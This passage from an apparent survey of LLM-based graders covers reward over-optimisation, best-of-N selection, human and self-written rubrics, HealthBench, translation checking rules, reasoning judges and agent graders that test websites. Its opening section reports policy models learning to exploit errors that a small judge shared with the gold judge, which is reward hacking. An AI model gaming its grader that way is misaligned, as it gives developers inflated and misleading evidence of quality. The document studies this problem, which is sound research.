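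The largest judge that gave a score directly, with 14 billion parameters, reached an agreement of 0.88 with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Yet all the models trained with such judges over-optimised, and most ended up with perfect scores from their own judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell with all four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They also fell with a 14-billion-parameter judge that was given rubrics from the gold judge, even though its agreement reached 0.90.

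A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters had slightly lower agreement on the fixed test, 0.86, but the gold scores of models trained with it kept rising, so the two kinds of judge ranked in opposite orders on the two measures. The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one of these models and found that they didn't deserve their gold scores. The model had learned to exploit errors that the small judge shared with the gold judge. It also won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where the judge was GPT-4.1.

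The possibility that two graders share an error weakens any experiment that uses one model (the gold grader) as the standard for another, including those of Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues. A rising gold score can mean that outputs improved or that they exploit an error in both graders. A falling gold score is stronger evidence, because it shows that the training grader was rewarding something the gold grader did not. Zhou and Wang avoided the problem by using answer keys, but this limited their study to questions with a single correct answer.

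Reasoning doesn't always give a grader an advantage in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which reasoning reward models beat answer-only ones on validation tasks, but their lead shrank and often reversed when researchers used the reward models to train other models.

### Best-of-N selection with current graders

Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so its effects are easier to calculate. The chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of the grader's ranking is 1 − 0.99^N, or 47% for N = 64. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the expected quality of the winner as

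V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N − 1) du

where Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at percentile u of the grader's ranking. As N grows, the weight moves towards u = 1. If Q never falls, V never falls. A decline with larger N is possible only if outputs near the top of the ranking are worse than those somewhat below them.

This formula doesn't need the assumption that equally good outputs get equal scores. Suppose instead that a score is true quality plus a random error that doesn't depend on quality. The result then depends on how common very large errors are:

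- With normally distributed errors, huge errors are so rare that an extreme score is still good evidence of quality, and a larger N keeps helping.
- With somewhat more frequent large errors, as in a Laplace distribution, quality levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score usually comes from a freak error, and the winner eventually becomes no better than a random output.

If a grader's errors are larger for bad outputs than for good ones, the output it scores highest can be worse than a random one, even when the errors are normally distributed. One simulated grader ordered 83% of pairs correctly and still led to a decline in output quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the same competition for the highest score when answers are either right or wrong. The result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers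 get the highest scores.

Declines may be uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt, and found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. They also had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets. None of the four reward models produced a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer, but one did when given only the answer. In that case, accuracy on the harder set peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by six points at N = 256.

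These results cover only answers that can be checked objectively, and a decline could still begin at a larger N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports quality rising and then falling with standard best-of-N selection, so the outcome depends on the grader and the task.

Selecting outputs with a grader can also inflate the grader's scores while barely changing quality. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judge them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap grew to 0.59, although the true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. With a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, the gap was still 0.38.

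How much of the possible gain a grader captures is therefore a more useful measure than whether quality declines. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls it the recovery rate:

recovery = (quality of the grader's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

For example, if random answers average 60 points and the best candidates average 80, a grader whose choices average 65 has a recovery rate of 25%.

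GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the possible gain, and found the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. As with the translation graders, much of the overall correlation is therefore weak evidence of an ability to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied.

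Comparing answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, the recovery rate was 21% when GPT-5 scored each answer separately and 61% when it compared them directly. On pairs where its separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, it picked the better answer about 78% of the time. Its accuracy was 66% when the two answers were close in quality and 94% when they were far apart. The set included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the overall figures. The advantage of direct comparison was less consistent when Landesberg tested choosing among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

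## Studies that change the grader: rubrics, checking rules, reasoning and tools

Letting a judge compare two answers can make it more accurate without giving it any new information about them. Researchers have also given judges rubrics, more time to reason, tools such as a web browser, and rules that name the mistake to look for. Some of these changes need no human input, while others rely on human judgements that are made before grading starts and that the grader can then reuse.

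### Human and self-written rubrics

A judge can write its own rubric, which made verdicts steadier in Feng and colleagues' test. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy depends on who writes the rubric. They took 1,147 pairs of responses from older benchmarks, favouring hard cases, such as those where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each instruction, people wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no items without seeing either response. The items could include requirements the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly visitors.

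The table shows how often each judge chose the response that people preferred, in percent.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

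Judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with a human rubric than with their own. Several gained about 27 points, reaching roughly 85%. The gain is probably smaller on ordinary pairs of responses, because the researchers selected pairs with misleading surface features and pairs on which judge models had reasoned badly. This selection explains why two judges scored well below 50% without a rubric.

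The judges' own rubrics often missed the main requirement of a request. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required a response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate. The effect was largest on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on fewer than 30% of pairs with its own rubrics and on about 90% with human ones. The human rubrics stated when a response should refuse.

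Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human items, and more than half of the items they produced matched no human item. An unmatched item may still be good, because the human rubrics list only essentials. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two items drawn at random from each human rubric.

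### Errors that remain with a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, the best judges still chose wrongly on about 15% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute some of these errors to ambiguous preferences and others to the way judges apply the rubric:

- A judge may notice that a response fails an essential requirement and choose it anyway. One user needed a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B was incomplete, then preferred it for its better explanation.
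- A judge may count the items met without regard to their importance.
- A judge may reward an attempt at an impossible task when it should reject it.
- When both responses meet every item, the judge has to find another reason to choose. In a pair about drinking enough water, it added a criterion of its own.

In the last case, both responses satisfy the rubric, so this isn't really a failure to apply it. The first three cases might become rarer if rubrics marked some items as compulsory and weighted the others.

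Rubrics can also describe more than minimum requirements. The rubrics tuned on expert writing and those refined on pairs of great answers both did this, using examples of strong work, so they also depended on information from outside the grader.

### The HealthBench grader and physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics written by physicians. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own set of criteria, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

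OpenAI compared these decisions with physicians' and reported a macro F1 score of 0.709, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria in this comparison as met, so a grader that marked everything as met would score about 0.44.

Two checks from 2026 gave similar results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the physicians' verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, while the physicians scored 0.681 against each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) used all 29,511 cases and an open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 compared with 0.672 for the physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, found that the physicians scored higher on a subset of 52 English conversations, at 0.728 compared with 0.667 to 0.674 for its graders. That subset is small, so the larger checks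 deserve more weight. As on MT-Bench, a slight lead over the human figure is weak evidence of better judgement.

Two graders can agree with physicians to a similar degree and still give different scores. On the consensus criteria, which apply across many conversations, Gemma-4-31B scored another model's answers 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader. But Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for single conversations. The physicians' verdicts cover only 34 consensus criteria, so they can't show which grader is right about the rest.

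*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They rarely disagreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because the study measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who approved it. When a conversation lacked necessary context or used ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Clearer test questions could therefore make the labels somewhat more reliable, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

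In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two groups of physicians made 82,500 rubric decisions each. Their disagreements were often about plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. LLM judges missed these same omissions in Li and colleagues' planted-error tests. A rubric doesn't settle such borderline cases unless it states how explicit an answer must be.

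Medical rubrics save human work mainly because they can be reused. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. This took 41,180 decisions but no new physicians, because physicians had already written the criteria and checked the grader.

### Rules that name the likely mistake

A rubric lists what a good output needs. A checking rule is narrower and describes one mistake that an output is likely to contain. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from such rules. The first version, from September 2026, has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages, with an average of 1.8 rules per input.

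One input is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The nurses must be men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a form of *sestra*, which implies they are women. A model that makes this mistake as a translator may also overlook it as a judge. The rule therefore states that the translation should not use *sestra* or a similar word because the nurses are men. A judge with this rule only has to check one word, which is much easier than noticing the problem without help.

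Contributors wrote each input, a correct translation and the rules. An input qualified for the benchmark only if the human translation passed every rule and at most two of about ten machine translations did. A second contributor who knew both languages then reviewed the input.

Zouhar and colleagues compared judges that scored translations from 0 to 100 with judges that checked the rules. The table shows the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles. The human scores come from 22 annotators, who rated 317 examples before seeing the rules. The judge's results cover an evaluation set of 911 examples.

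| Translator | Average human score | Average score from ordinary judge | Passed all rules, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 81.4 | 90.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 95.3 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 71.5 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 61.1 | 74.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 57.7 | 65.6 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 52.9 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 48.4 | 1.1 |

As an ordinary judge, Gemini scored its own translations above the human ones. When it checked translations against the rules, it marked more than 60% of its own as failing. It could therefore detect many of its own errors that it had not penalised as an ordinary judge.

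Across six judge models, the rankings based on rules had a Kendall's tau of 0.905 with the human ranking, compared with an average of 0.349 for ordinary judges. The table contains 21 pairs of translators, so a tau of 0.905 means the rules reversed only one pair, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which people scored almost equally.

Much of this advantage comes from the human translations, which had to pass the rules to enter the benchmark and which ordinary judges often ranked too low. Without the human translations, tau is about 0.87 for the rules and 0.60 for ordinary judges, so the gap is about half as large. The six translators are also easy to rank because they differ so much in quality.

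These results measure agreement about whole systems. Zouhar and colleagues do not report how often a single pass-or-fail verdict matches a person's. The closest evidence is how often the judges accepted the human translations, which should pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 99.9% of them, but that means little because the same model had screened the submissions. The other five judges accepted between 90.0% and 99.8%, so the one with the lowest rate probably rejects about one correct translation in ten. There is no similar check on how often judges accept a translation that breaks a rule.

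Reading the rules also changed the human annotators' scores. Their average for the human translations rose from 81.4 to 90.8, and their average for Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations fell from 77.0 to 68.1. Some annotators had presumably missed the errors at first, and others may have seen them but thought them less serious than the contributor did.

The rules that models wrote for themselves helped much less than the human rules. Without rules, 7.3% of the models' translations passed. With rules they had written beforehand, 13.0% passed, and with the human rules, 89.8% passed. Most failures therefore came from not anticipating the problem, since the models could usually solve it once they knew about it.

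Checking rules still require human work, but people do it before the grading starts. Contributors tried about ten inputs for each one they submitted successfully, and reviewers had to check the results. After that, a judge can apply the rules to any new translator for about $1 per thousand translations. But a rule covers only the mistake its writer foresaw, so a translation can pass and still contain a different error. Two translations that both pass are tied, even if one reads much better.

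### What reasoning adds

Making a grader reason for longer requires no new information from people. A reasoning-trained judge writes out an analysis before its verdict, and training rewards it when the verdict is correct. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models this way on 22,000 pairs of responses without human preference labels. For mathematics, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. For ordinary requests, a model produced the worse response by altering the request and answering the altered version, so the response was fluent but answered the wrong question. One of the rewards required the verdict to be correct whichever response was shown first.

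The table shows accuracy before and after training, in percent. The last two rows come from PPE, a benchmark with one set of pairs that have checkable answers and another with votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Test | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
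| PPE, human preferences | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The larger judge became much better at finding the correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people would prefer. Its gain of 0.4 points on about 10,000 preference pairs is within the margin of error. Some of the improvement on JudgeBench may come from steadier verdicts when the order of the two answers changes. Steadier verdicts can explain less of the 7.2-point gain on PPE's checkable answers, because that test showed each pair in only one order. Generating 32 verdicts and taking the most common one added at most 1.5 points to the overall PPE score.

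DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model with no special training as a judge, scored 68.9% on JudgeBench and 68.0% on the human preferences. Its results show the same contrast between checkable errors and preferences.

Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning by running the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) did this with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. Reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points and less than doubled the computation. Showing the non-reasoning models worked examples raised accuracy less and took more than eight times as much computation.

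*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared grading with and without reasoning, using Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Reasoning improved accuracy most on mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge, accuracy rose little and sometimes fell, because the longer analysis could introduce irrelevant considerations. Reasoning also helped larger models less, since they were already more accurate without it. In three sets of training and test pairs, reasoning used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

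A developer can therefore reserve reasoning for the comparisons that need it. The researchers trained a small program to predict, from the question and the two responses, when reasoning would help. On data like its training data, using this program was at least as accurate as reasoning every time and took about half the compute. Training the program required pairs with known labels.

Reasoning did not help reward models much on RubricBench. Three models that write out their reasoning scored 44.6% to 50.7%, while three that only give a score reached 47.1% to 50.3%. The chosen pairs contained requirements that users hadn't stated, and a longer analysis helps little if it misses them.

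Reasoning judges can also learn from another judge during training. In a study by Liu and colleagues, reasoning judges trained stronger models, but those models learned to exploit the judges' errors. The study found that the judges worked well only if they had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, not just its final scores. In that experiment, too, the improvement depended partly on richer information from outside the judge.

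### Graders that run code and check sources

Some errors are easier to find by testing an output than by reasoning about it. For example, if a user asks for a reply of exactly 100 words, a judge can write a short program to count them. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TIR-Judge, which learns to write such programs, run them and revise its reasoning based on the results. At 4 billion parameters, a version trained entirely by trial and error did 1.2% better than one that was first trained on worked examples. This suggests that a judge can learn to use code without demonstrations from people or a stronger model.

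Checking an answer against its sources requires a different kind of tool. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an 8-billion-parameter classifier, to decide whether the web pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported their statements. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave this advice.

HallOumi agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. When it disagreed, it was usually too strict, rejecting a statement that the coders found supported in 16 of the 19 cases. It could not assess nearly half of the 24,060 statements because they had no citation or a cited page was unavailable. Whether the sources supported an overview was unrelated to the overview's accuracy under the physicians' rubrics. A source check can therefore find unsupported claims, but it is a poor substitute for checking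 whether the advice is right and complete.

### The agent that tested websites

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, tested whether a judge does better when it can use the product it is grading. They collected 654 pairs of web applications, each pair built by two models for the same request. People with software experience used a detailed rubric for each request to pick the better application or call a tie.

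Ordinary judges read the code and usually saw a screenshot. The best, GPT-4.1, agreed with the human labels on 70.3% of pairs when it compared two applications directly, while human evaluators agreed on 84.6%. The researchers also built a multi-step agent, in which one part planned the tests from the rubric, another operated the website through its buttons and menus, and a third summarised the results. This agent agreed with the labels only 60.6% of the time.

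This comparison makes the agent look worse than it was, because the agent graded each application separately. Ordinary judges that also graded applications separately, on five-point scales, agreed between 45.0% and 63.9% of the time, and only two of the 17 beat the agent. But when GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 used the yes-or-no rubrics, they reached 65.0% and 66.3% without opening the website. Access to the website therefore didn't make up for the agent's other faults.

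Some of the agent's test plans were too vague to separate the two applications, and others were so specific that a harmless difference counted as a failure. The agent also got lost on websites or misread what had happened, and each mistake affected the later steps. Both kinds of grader could be too literal. They rejected a website with a star rating for "Presentation" because the rubric asked for "Demonstration", although people recognised that it served the same purpose.

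A second test, with 502 single features, shows how the two approaches fail. The true-positive rate is the share of working features that a grader accepted. The false-positive rates are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Li and colleagues report.

| Grader | Method | True-positive rate, % | False-positive rate, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Uses the website | 70 | 19 | 75.1 |
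| GPT-4.1 | Reads the code | 90 | 44 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reads the code | 94 | 51 | 73.7 |

The graders that read code accepted about half of the broken features, because code can look right and still not work. The agent accepted far fewer broken features but rejected 30% of the working ones, often because it failed to operate them. The agent was better at catching subtle errors, though its overall accuracy doesn't reflect this.

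Combining the methods raised agreement on the full comparisons by only 1.2 or 1.3 points, or about eight pairs. The rule for combining them may partly explain the small gain. It accepted an interactive feature if either grader did, which recovers working features that the agent couldn't operate but also keeps every broken one that the code reader accepted. The agent and the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents probably make fewer mistakes when using websites.

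People also contributed less to these rubrics than to those in *RubricBench*, since a model wrote most of them from a few examples. In a trial, two annotators agreed on 65.0% of verdicts without a rubric, 92.0% with human-written rubrics and 90.0% with model-written ones. Most of the gain came from ties, since the annotators already agreed on 91.3% of verdicts without a rubric when ties were excluded. The model-written rubrics gave people a common standard, but the trial doesn't show that it was the right one. People could also recognise a feature equivalent to the one a rubric described, which the judges often couldn't.

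### A better grader or better information

*RubricBench* allows the most direct comparison between improving the grader and supplying information, because it tests both changes on the same pairs. GPT-4o-mini is right 46.7% of the time with its own rubrics. Replacing it with Gemini 3 Pro raises accuracy by 13.7 points, to 60.4%. Keeping GPT-4o-mini and giving it human rubrics raises accuracy by 26.7 points, to 73.4%. With the human rubrics, the other six judges all score between 82.5% and 85.3%, so there is little benefit in paying for the strongest of them.

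Checkable tasks are the main exception. The reasoning judges in *J1* gained 4 to 19 points on tests of correctness without any human preference labels. A judge can produce the missing information itself when it can work out a sum or run a program, but it can't work out an unstated purpose, a local convention or a physician's view of what an answer must include unless it has already learned them.

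Neither reasoning nor the use of rubrics and checking rules has yet solved how to rank two good outputs. Reasoning barely improved the larger *J1* judge's predictions of human preferences, and rubrics and checking rules produce a tie when both outputs meet every requirement. To break that tie, people would have to specify which other qualities matter and how to weigh them, and they may not agree.
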